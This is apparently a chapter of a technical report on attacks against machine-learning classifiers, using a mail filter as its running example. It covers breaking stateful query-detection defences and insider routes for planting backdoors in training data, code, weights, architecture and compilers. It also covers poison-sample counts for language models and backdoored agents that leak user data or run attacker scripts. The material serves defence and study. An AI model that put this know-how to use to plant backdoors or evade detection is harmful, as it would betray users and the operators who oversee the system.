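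Blacklight, a defence from 2022, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), it rounds the pixel values, computes hashes (short fingerprints) of many small segments of the image, and keeps 50 of them. If a new query shares too many hashes with an earlier one, Blacklight rejects it without closing any account. It clears its memory about once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years for the fastest successful attack. In their tests, no attack succeeded while the defence was running.

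Feng and colleagues broke Blacklight and three similar defences by learning from which queries were rejected. Their method first sends groups of queries with different amounts of random change and uses bisection to find the smallest amount that the defence rarely rejects. It then uses changes of at least that size to estimate slopes, take steps and locate the boundary, and replaces any query that the defence still rejects. They added this method to six existing attacks. On several datasets, the best of the modified attacks succeeded almost every time against each of the four defences, whereas the original attacks had hardly ever succeeded against the strongest one. One of the four was designed for malware detection on industrial devices. They also tried several changes to the defences, but the attacks' success rates stayed high.

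A mail filter could hide the rejections by treating them as ordinary blocks. The attacker would see "blocked" whether the file looked malicious or merely resembled an earlier one. But they could detect the similarity check by sending slightly different copies of a harmless document and seeing which were blocked. The filter would also block ordinary customers, who often send near-identical files, such as an invoice template that a company mails to thousands of people.

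If the operator widens its definition of "similar" queries, it can catch more attacks but also stops more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off and how it depends on the spread of the attacker's queries.

#### Scores that drift over time

Lee and colleagues proposed a way to ease the trade-off in June 2026. Frames from a security camera look alike, but their scores should go up and down more or less at random. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The method first collects groups of similar queries, using a broad and partly random definition of similarity that is hard for attackers to work out. Once a group contains 15 queries, it takes the score for the class predicted for the first query and applies the Ljung–Box test to the sequence:

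Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ²/(n − k).

n is the number of queries, and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k places apart. The sum runs over the values of k tested. If 15 scores fall by the same amount each time, ρ₁ is 0.8, and Q for neighbouring scores alone is 11.7. Independent scores would produce a value that high only about 0.06% of the time. The method raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%. The operator always has the scores, so the method can use them even if users see only labels.

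Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

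Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. In a separate test with 100 sequences of successive stills, the new method raised no false alarms, while Blacklight's default settings flagged 96 to 100 of the sequences, depending on the dataset. The 6% false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of alarms.

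The tests against adaptive attackers are less convincing. Attacks improved with the method of Feng and colleagues never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues tested them only against the first stage, on 20 images from each dataset. The same attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, which hardly fits the results Feng and colleagues reported, so the attacks may have been weaker than they could be. Nobody tried to fool the second stage, which an attacker might do by sending queries in a random order or mixing in similar files whose scores jump up and down.

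### What the false alarms cost

Suppose the mail filter receives 10 million queries a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. A detector catches 95% of the hostile queries and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the others. It produces

- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 true alerts
- 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in 12 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the provider needs 114 people working eight hours a day to read them all. A better detection rate barely helps, since catching every hostile query would add only 50 true alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

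Chen and colleagues set their threshold to give the 0.1% false-alert rate used in this example. They noted that this rate was already 50 times lower than in some earlier work, and that a real service might need an even lower one. If the 6% rate from the ImageNet test applied to the provider's harmless queries, the provider would get 600,000 false alerts a day.

Counting alerts per account helps a lot. Suppose the 10 million files come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and the provider investigates any account with at least three alerts. If false alarms are independent, about 15 harmless accounts reach three in a day. Ten attackers sending 100 queries each would cause about 95 alerts each, so the analysts would have about 25 accounts to check, ten of them hostile. But false alarms probably aren't independent, because one company's invoices all look alike. An attacker who spreads the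 1,000 queries over 1,000 accounts also causes at most one alert in each, so the provider investigates none of them.

### Ordinary service controls

The provider can make it more expensive to have many accounts. *ADAGE* (2025), a paper on stopping people from copying a model through its answers, mentions identity checks by a trusted third party and puzzles that take computation to solve. If a verified account costs an attacker $5 and the provider closes it after ten flagged queries, the 953 flagged queries that HopSkipJump needed on ImageNet would cost about $480. That may deter an ordinary spammer, but probably not someone trying to break into a bank.

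A mail provider could count blocked files per receiving mailbox rather than per sender. An attacker can send each file from a new address, but needs access to a mailbox at the provider to see whether the file arrived. However, a customer to whom criminals send a lot of malware would look much the same as an attacker, so closing mailboxes automatically would be unwise.

Throttling limits how many files an account can test in a given time. At 50 attachments a day, an attack with 328 queries would take about a week from one mailbox. Stealthy attacks send huge numbers of unflagged queries, so they would need far more mailboxes. Throttling is therefore most effective against the attacks that a limit on flagged queries misses. Panebianco and colleagues add that a firewall may detect an unusual burst of queries even when an attack evades stateful detection. Companies that receive a lot of mail would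 need a higher limit, which the provider could grant after checking who they are.

Delaying each answer slows any attack that needs one result to choose the next query. With a one-hour delay, 328 such queries take almost two weeks, and the provider will have retrained the filter in the meantime. Attacks that send many queries at once lose less time. HopSkipJump, for example, can test all its random points around the boundary together. The provider would have to delay the delivery itself, because the attacker is watching the mailbox, and few customers would accept an hour's wait for every attachment. It could limit the delay to files that unknown senders send to recently opened mailboxes.

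Human reviewers can recognise things that a similarity score misses, such as 40 versions of one PDF that differ only in their hidden objects. They need to see the whole series, so the provider has to log each file's fingerprint, score, sender, recipient and time. Keeping full copies would create a privacy risk, which is one reason Chen and colleagues stored only the compressed form of each picture. Fingerprints take up little space. At 50 hashes of 32 bytes per file, the fingerprints of 10 million files a day take up 16 gigabytes, or just under six terabytes a year. A provider that cleared this log every night would miss an attacker who sends ten files a day for a month.

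## How can an insider plant a backdoor, and what access does each route need?

Query limits, misleading scores and similarity checks all make a search harder, but an insider who plants a backdoor doesn't need to search. In the two-feature mail filter, one extra number is enough. Suppose the filter now computes

σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 10x₃ − 2),

where x₃ is 1 if a file carries the trigger, an odd string in its metadata, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary files keep exactly the scores they had before, and the malware at (1.5, 1) still scores 0.881. If the attacker adds the string, the score drops to σ(−8) = 0.0003. The same string lets through any other file that would otherwise score below 0.99995.

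Further training may not change the weight. The algorithm adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and x₃ is 0 in every ordinary file, so training on ordinary files leaves its weight at −10. The −10 remains if the provider starts each week from last week's weights, unless the training procedure also shrinks weights that the data don't support. Retraining from scratch removes it.

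A neural network has no separate slot for x₃. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally run a second network to detect the trigger and merge its output with the first network's. In their scenario the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker must find weights that make one network do both jobs. An insider may have more freedom, and published research covers five places where they could plant the backdoor.

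| What the insider alters | What they can do without | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Access to the code or weights | Wrongly labelled files in the training set, and the record of who added them |
| Training code | The data, the training run and the finished model | The source code and its history; slower training |
| Weights | The training data and training code | A weights file that differs from the one the training run produced |
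| Model architecture | The data and the final weights | An extra connection in the model's definition |
| Compiler or other build tool | Any change to the data, training code or trained model | The build tool and the compiled file |

### Training data and labels

To poison the mail filter's data, an insider would add the trigger to some malware samples, label them "harmless" and put them in the training set. The rest of the malware keeps its correct label, so the training algorithm can fit both groups only by treating the trigger as strong evidence that a file is harmless.

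Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits before turning to street signs. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. They tested all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. The backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. In a more complicated version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one, which worked over 99% of the time. Some filters in the network's first layer seemed only to detect the trigger.

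A data engineer or labelling contractor could have write access to the training data, but that may not always be enough. For some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change training settings such as the step size before the network would fit the poisoned data. Someone with access only to the data could not have done that. The poisoned files also remain as evidence as long as the provider keeps the training set.

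### Training code

An engineer can plant a backdoor by altering the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, without touching the stored data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) did this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They call the attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the task and the kind of data.

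For each batch of examples, the altered code makes temporary copies with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. It then computes

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor,

where ℓ_main is the usual loss on the original examples and ℓ_backdoor is the loss on the copies. A model can make ℓ small only by answering ordinary inputs correctly and triggered inputs as the attacker wants. An optional third term rewards the model for passing a particular backdoor test.

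In the three-feature filter the two goals hardly conflict, because ℓ_main doesn't depend on the weight of x₃. In a neural network both goals depend on mostly the same weights, so the coefficients α₀ and α₁ matter. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy suffers. An attacker who never sees the model can't adjust the coefficients by trial and error, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a standard method that chooses them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss and picks the nonnegative coefficients, adding up to 1, that give the weighted average of the gradients the smallest length.

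Suppose the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and that of the backdoor loss is (0, 3). With both coefficients at 0.5, the combined gradient is (0.5, 1.5), and a small descent step reduces the backdoor loss nine times as fast as the main loss. The method instead sets the coefficients to 0.9 for the main loss and 0.1 for the backdoor loss. The combined gradient is (0.9, 0.3), and both losses fall at the same rate.

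The attack worked on several tasks. The last column shows how often the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present.

| Task and trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, pattern of 9 pixels | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| ImageNet photographs, a single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Film reviews, a certain director's name | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |
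| Counting faces, a single pixel that switches the model to identifying four people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |

The film-review backdoor differs from the others because nobody has to alter the input. Any review that mentions the director triggers it, and the model classifies the review as positive. A similar backdoor in the mail filter could let through every document that mentions a particular company, including those from senders who don't know the backdoor exists.

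Code review can find this kind of backdoor because the added lines are visible. But in the three popular machine-learning libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automated tests checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct. The attack also slows training and uses more memory. The researchers reduced this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches and, in some experiments, by waiting until training was nearly finished. An operator could notice the remaining slowdown only by knowing how long a normal run takes on the same hardware.

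### Direct changes to the weights

An insider with a copy of the finished model and permission to replace it can plant a backdoor without any training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained image classifiers by hand. They found neurons that contribute almost nothing to ordinary accuracy, strengthened their response to the trigger, and connected them to the class the attacker wants. The attacker needs about 100 sample inputs of the same general kind the model classifies. These may come from public sources, so the attacker does not need the training data. On four datasets and four architectures, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 3%.

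Gu and colleagues had already used a simple weight edit in 2017 to strengthen the street-sign backdoor that survived retraining on Swedish signs. They multiplied the inputs to the US model's trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining it. The resulting Swedish model classified 45.1% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with 61.6% without the edit and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor. The edit also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

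A weight edit leaves no odd training files or suspicious code. A checksum recorded when training finished will expose the edit, but if the insider changes the weights before anyone computes the checksum, it will match the backdoored model. Hong and colleagues suggest that an outside trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that the weights came from the agreed training procedure.

### The model's architecture

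The architecture is the list of layers in a network and the connections between them. Engineers usually write it as code and keep it when they discard old weights, so a backdoor placed there can survive training from scratch. In the mail filter, an insider could write "−10x₃" into the formula, with the −10 as a fixed number instead of a trainable weight. Weekly retraining would then replace the weights for x₁ and x₂ but not the −10.

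In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues similarly backdoored image classifiers by adding a connection that carries the original image past the early layers to a simple trigger detector. The detector outputs roughly zero on images without the trigger, so the network behaves normally. When the trigger is present, the detector adds such large values to the later layers that the network's answer becomes useless. The detector needs the original image because nobody could predict what the trigger would look like after several layers of unknown weights.

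They compared this attack with poisoned data and with hand-edited weights. They trained 50 models for each attack and kept the one with the strongest backdoor among those with at least 75% ordinary accuracy, as a real attacker could. The accuracy figures in the table are for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

| Attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning on new road signs | After training from scratch |
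|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

The result for edited weights is surprising because Hong and colleagues designed their edits to withstand fine-tuning. They kept the altered neurons close to zero on ordinary inputs so that further training would not change them, just as it does not change the weight of x₃. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used their own implementation and fine-tuned the model on a different country's signs, which perhaps activated neurons that the original images had not.

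An architectural backdoor gives the attacker less control than the other kinds. The attacker doesn't know what the later layers will learn, so in this experiment they could make the model fail but not choose its answer. When the model failed, it tended to give the same answer each time, but that answer could change during training. If that answer were "malicious" in the mail filter, the trigger would block the attacker's own files. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say a targeted attack needs components that treat the classes differently, as the mail filter's fixed −10 does.

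The extra connection is visible in the model's code, but it may not stand out, because several slightly different versions of well-known architectures already circulate and automatic design tools produce networks that are hard to read. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for these backdoors and that benchmarks rarely cover compilers. Researchers therefore know less about how common or noticeable such changes are.

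### Compilers and other build tools

Before a model goes into service, a compiler often translates it into instructions for particular hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls this step can insert a backdoor. Inspecting the data, the training code or the trained weights cannot reveal the backdoor, because it is added later. They conclude that provenance, the verifiable record of where a model came from, has to cover the compiler and the hardware specification as well as the data and architecture. At the mail provider, the person with this access might be a build engineer who has never worked on the filter.

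A backdoor can also work through a compiler that nobody has tampered with. Compilers merge and reorder calculations to save time, which can change the result because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many models use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences inside a neural network are normally tiny, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that turns them into a backdoor. In tests covering six models, three compilers and two hardware set-ups, the attacked models behaved like clean ones before compilation. Afterwards, the trigger worked 100% of the time and ordinary behaviour stayed the same. In a separate check of 100 existing models, 31 had natural triggers linked to such deviations.

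An insider who used this attack would need to modify the model but not the compiler. If the mail provider tests the filter before compiling it, the backdoor won't show, because the filter still classifies files with the trigger correctly. Testing the compiled version reveals the backdoor only if a test file happens to contain the trigger.

An insider can also make some of these changes after release. For example, an administrator can swap the weights file on a mail server. An insider who can write to the training data doesn't need access after release, but has to know how much poisoned data is enough to plant the backdoor.

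### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers long described poisoning by its share of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, it becomes harder as datasets grow because the attacker must poison more examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true of language models, which generate text instead of assigning classes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

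The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. In the standard set-up, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples can also backdoor a safety classifier.

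The mail filter gives one reason why clean data may not dilute the poison. Suppose the insider adds n copies of the malware at (1.5, 1), each with the trigger and the label "harmless". The many ordinary files keep the first two weights and the constant where they are, so training only has to find w₃, the weight of the trigger. With a typical penalty on large weights, it minimises

n · log(1 + e^(2 + w₃)) + w₃²/2.

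With four poisoned files, w₃ is −2 and the triggered malware scores exactly 0.5, so the filter still blocks it. With five, w₃ is about −2.22 and the score is 0.44, so the file gets through. The number of ordinary files doesn't appear in the formula because x₃ is 0 in all of them and they don't affect w₃, so five poisoned files are enough whether the provider trains on ten thousand ordinary files or ten million.

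The result depends on how the provider sets the penalty. Many training programs average the loss over all the files before adding the penalty, which effectively makes the penalty grow with the dataset. The insider then needs a fixed share of the files instead of a fixed number. The toy filter therefore can't show which rule applies to a large neural network, and Souly and colleagues don't claim to know. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, which would explain why packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient.

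Their results cover simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that companies do afterwards. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What the theory proves

An attacker can compensate for having few poisoned examples by using a more conspicuous trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out this trade-off exactly for a model with a single neuron,

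f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The sign of f(x) determines the decision. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum, as in the mail filter. In the second, the neuron measures the input along one direction u and squares the result. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples a distance α in the trigger's direction, and relabels them as the other class.

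If the model computes only a weighted sum, the poison shifts its weights in proportion to πα. The trigger also moves the input a distance α, so it changes the output in proportion to πα². To keep the success rate constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to 1/√π, so poison that is 100 times rarer needs a trigger ten times as strong.

If the model can learn which direction to square, the best direction for detecting the poison is that of the trigger, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. The poison then makes β proportional to πα², and squaring a triggered input contributes another factor of α². The effect on the output is therefore proportional to πα⁴, so α needs to grow only in proportion to 1/π^(1/4). If the poison is 100 times rarer, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong.

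For a model that classifies 93% of clean inputs correctly, the formulas for rare poison give the trigger strength needed for a 90% success rate, measured in standard deviations of the data along the trigger's direction:

| Share of the class poisoned | Weighted sum only | With a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

The theorem also shows that clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is far too small to notice when there is little poison. This is because the poison shifts the decision boundary slightly towards one class and away from the other, and the gains and losses cancel to first order. With rare poison, neither version of the model reaches a 100% success rate, however strong the trigger, and the limit in this example is about 98%.

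The proof relies on generous assumptions: an effectively infinite training set, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a neuron that starts with the best possible direction. When Seddik and Seddik instead trained the neuron to find the direction, it reached 60% to 95% of the ideal alignment. Their main comparison with image datasets is also less realistic than it looks, because they drew artificial data from bell curves fitted to the images. They did separately find that an ordinary neural network needs a weaker trigger when it learns its own features than when its features stay fixed.

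Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents remains enough even as their share of the data falls. The result makes that finding less surprising but doesn't predict it. The theory includes only the share of poisoned data, not the count, and a smaller share needs a somewhat stronger trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 20, the trigger strength α has to roughly double.

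### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. Adding the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 made the network misread 9.8% of them. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate was 6.2%, so the increase didn't come from having more data in general.

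With only the poisoned images of 0 to 4, either the digit or the patch could account for the label 7. Clean images of the same digits rule out the digit, so the network learns to link the patch to 7 and applies that rule to other digits. On 0 to 4, the digits that Clarke and colleagues poisoned, the patch almost always worked with or without the clean images.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned a certain name. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for requests without the name, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned the name, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when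 30% of the lists came from the model told to answer in German, and was zero when all or none of them did.

They describe the pattern with a simple regression formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to change the model through training. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. L is then 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.06, so no amount of clean data makes up for having too few poisoned examples. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned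 examples.

The formula doesn't account for all the results. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. The backdoor also weakened again when the poisoned data was so diluted that a typical batch contained none of it. All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning on small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs when a large model is trained from scratch.

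A mail provider already trains on a lot of ordinary malware, so the insider doesn't need to supply the contrast. The finding matters more for someone checking a suspicious batch of files. Even if a test model trained on that batch alone shows no backdoor, the same files may still produce one in the full training set.

### When the share matters

Clean data can also cancel the poison if they contain the trigger with the correct label. Suppose m genuine malware files in the mail provider's collection already contain the string and are labelled "malicious", and the insider adds n similar files labelled "harmless". With no penalty on the weights, the best-fitting score for such a file is m/(n + m). The insider then has to add more than m files, so a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data requires far fewer poisoned files. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on human preference ratings for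 language models that failed to produce a universal backdoor when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

Poisoning a larger share of the training images can make the trigger more reliable but cause more errors on clean images, as Gu and colleagues found in their digit experiments. Their attack needed no more than 10% of the images to be poisoned.

The share of training files that are poisoned also affects how likely someone is to find one by chance. If 250 of 100,000 files are poisoned and an analyst examines 3,000 at random, the analyst will almost certainly see at least one. If 250 of 10 million are poisoned, the chance is about 7%. The same 250 files are therefore harder to find in a larger training set, even if they are just as effective.

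An insider who runs the whole training process has little reason to limit how much of the data they poison. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that most research limits the attacker to poisoning about 5% of the data or less, because it assumes that the attacker must hide from the model's builder. A builder who is the attacker can poison all of the data and rewrite the examples. Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a language model's answers about a chosen topic. Even with this much control, the attacks made models negative about the topic far more easily than positive.

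## How can a model be changed after release, and have insiders done it?

The mail provider releases a new filter every week, so an insider who misses one release can try again at the next. Between releases, staff also change the threshold, the list of exempt senders and the code around the model. The accuracy check covers one set of weights on one day. If somebody alters the system afterwards, the recorded result stays the same but no longer describes the system running on the mail servers.

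Some people with write access may not work for the provider, because many companies run their models on rented platforms. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into two such platforms, run by SAP and Hugging Face, through misconfigurations and weak isolation between customers. An intruder with that access could have started to modify the models stored there.

### One weekly update

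On Monday, a program collects the past week's user reports. An employee with access to the database could edit them, but may not need to, because anyone with a few mailboxes can press "this was safe". In the toy filter, five malware files that contained the trigger and were labeled "harmless" were enough to plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues mention attackers who gradually shifted what Gmail's spam classifier treats as unwanted, though they were outsiders and used no hidden trigger. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can also poison a pipeline that automatically retrains a safety classifier on newly discovered attacks.

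On Tuesday, contractors label the files that the reports don't clearly identify as malicious or harmless. If a contractor deliberately marks a few malicious files as harmless, the evidence looks the same as an honest mistake.

On Wednesday, a data engineer assembles the files for fine-tuning, which means further training from the existing weights. The engineer can add files or leave some out. If the engineer leaves out every sample of a new malware family, the filter may not learn to recognise it, and the omission leaves no mislabelled file for anyone to find. Files from outside sources can also change between updates. Parts of some large public datasets are hosted on web domains that sometimes expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that whoever buys such a domain can replace files that developers still download and trust.

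On Thursday, the training program produces new weights. The provider tests them and saves them to a file, which the mail servers load on Friday. Before then, anyone with write access to the file store can replace the file. The replacement might contain a backdoor, or it might be the provider's own filter from last year, which misses newer malware.

The threshold, the allow-list and the wrapper code can change at any time. With the threshold at 0.9, the example malware gets through with its usual score of 0.881. The allow-list names senders or file types that skip the filter, so their files never get a score. The wrapper code is the ordinary software that unpacks an attachment, turns it into features, calls the model and acts on the score. It needs a rule for when the model takes too long to return a score. If the rule is to deliver the file, a developer who cuts the time limit from ten seconds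 to one will let some large attachments through without a score, and the change will look like an attempt to speed up the mail.

### Trained-in behaviour, swapped files and changed settings

These changes differ in the access they need, how fast they work and how hard they are to undo.

| | Behaviour trained in | Weight file swapped | Setting or wrapper code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Write access to reports, labels or training data | Write access to the file store or the mail servers | Administrator rights, or permission to release code |
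| Takes effect | At the next update or later | When the servers load the file | Often within minutes |
| To undo it | Find the poisoned files, remove them and retrain, probably from scratch | Reinstall the right file, if a trustworthy copy exists | Restore the old value or code |
| After the next weekly update | May remain | Gone, unless fine-tuning starts from the swapped file | Remains, because the update replaces only the weights |

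An insider who wants to get a single file past a classifier would presumably change a setting. A trained-in backdoor takes longer to plant and is less certain to work, but it keeps working after the insider has left the company and lost access. It also leaves the settings as administrators expect them.

The delay can be longer than a week. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or clicking through web pages. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to send the user's private data to the attacker's server. With about 4,000 clean training examples, adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 made the backdoor work 1% of the time, and 100 made it work 97% of the time. If the mail filter behaved the same way and an insider added ten poisoned files a week to a training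 set that the provider keeps, even a test for this particular trigger would find almost nothing for the first eight weeks, but the backdoor would be reliable after the tenth.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Training on ordinary files leaves the toy filter's trigger weight at −10 unless the training procedure shrinks weights that the data don't support. If it shrinks them by 5% at each weekly update, the trigger's weight after n updates is −10 × 0.95ⁿ. The example malware gets past the filter as long as that weight is below −2, so the backdoor works for 31 weeks.

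The backdoor may disappear sooner if the attacker uses it carelessly. When recipients report the malware that reached them, files containing the odd string are labeled "malicious", and the next update starts to push the string's weight back up.

Large networks are harder to predict, so researchers have to test them. Boisvert and colleagues took agents that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned them on clean data, as a company would if it downloaded a compromised model and adapted it. For tasks that involve calling tools, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from airline bookings, the task on which they tested the agents. For web browsing, they reused the dataset that had carried the poison, with the poisoned examples removed. After fine-tuning, the trigger still worked over 90% of the time in the tool-calling tasks and 100% of the time in web browsing. The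 agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first.

Those backdoors were unusually strong to begin with. Half of the original training examples were poisoned in the first setting and a quarter in the second, which is more than an insider could easily hide. In a separate test, Boisvert and colleagues started from a model trained with 5% poisoned data, or 200 examples. They trained it further on 200 tasks without the trigger, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each task it completes successfully. Success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward did not discourage the backdoor, because the trigger never appeared and the poisoned examples had taught the model to complete the user's task as well as leak the data.

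#### Poison from the first stage of training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the data much earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Their attacker can only add documents to the web text used in this stage. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it.

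The clean part of the training had three stages: imitating good examples, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for the largest model. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produces the malicious command.

| Trigger | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
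|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a certain company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of ten identical characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tests. Right after pretraining, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Later training on clean examples taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. A company that tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

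The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. The results above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that showed the behaviour, the file-path attack succeeded on only 3.2% of requests after all the clean training. They suspect that clean conversations overwrite a habit of answering in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the prose documents and the file path, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

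Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% rate over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt. That is still dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. A mail filter usually gives the same file the same score every time, so an attacker would have to vary the file rather than resend it.

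The results for smaller amounts of poison are less reliable. The rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, but on only 0.8% with 20 times as much poison. Each figure comes from a single training run, and runs differ a lot. In one run at the full 0.1%, the string worked on 20.0% of requests, about twice the three-run average of 10.5%.

Backdoors were less persistent in the experiments by Bober-Irizar and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues, where further training weakened or removed some of them. Evidently, neither a defender nor an attacker can be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training. The mail provider would need to know what happens over dozens of updates with fresh data, but none of these studies tested that.

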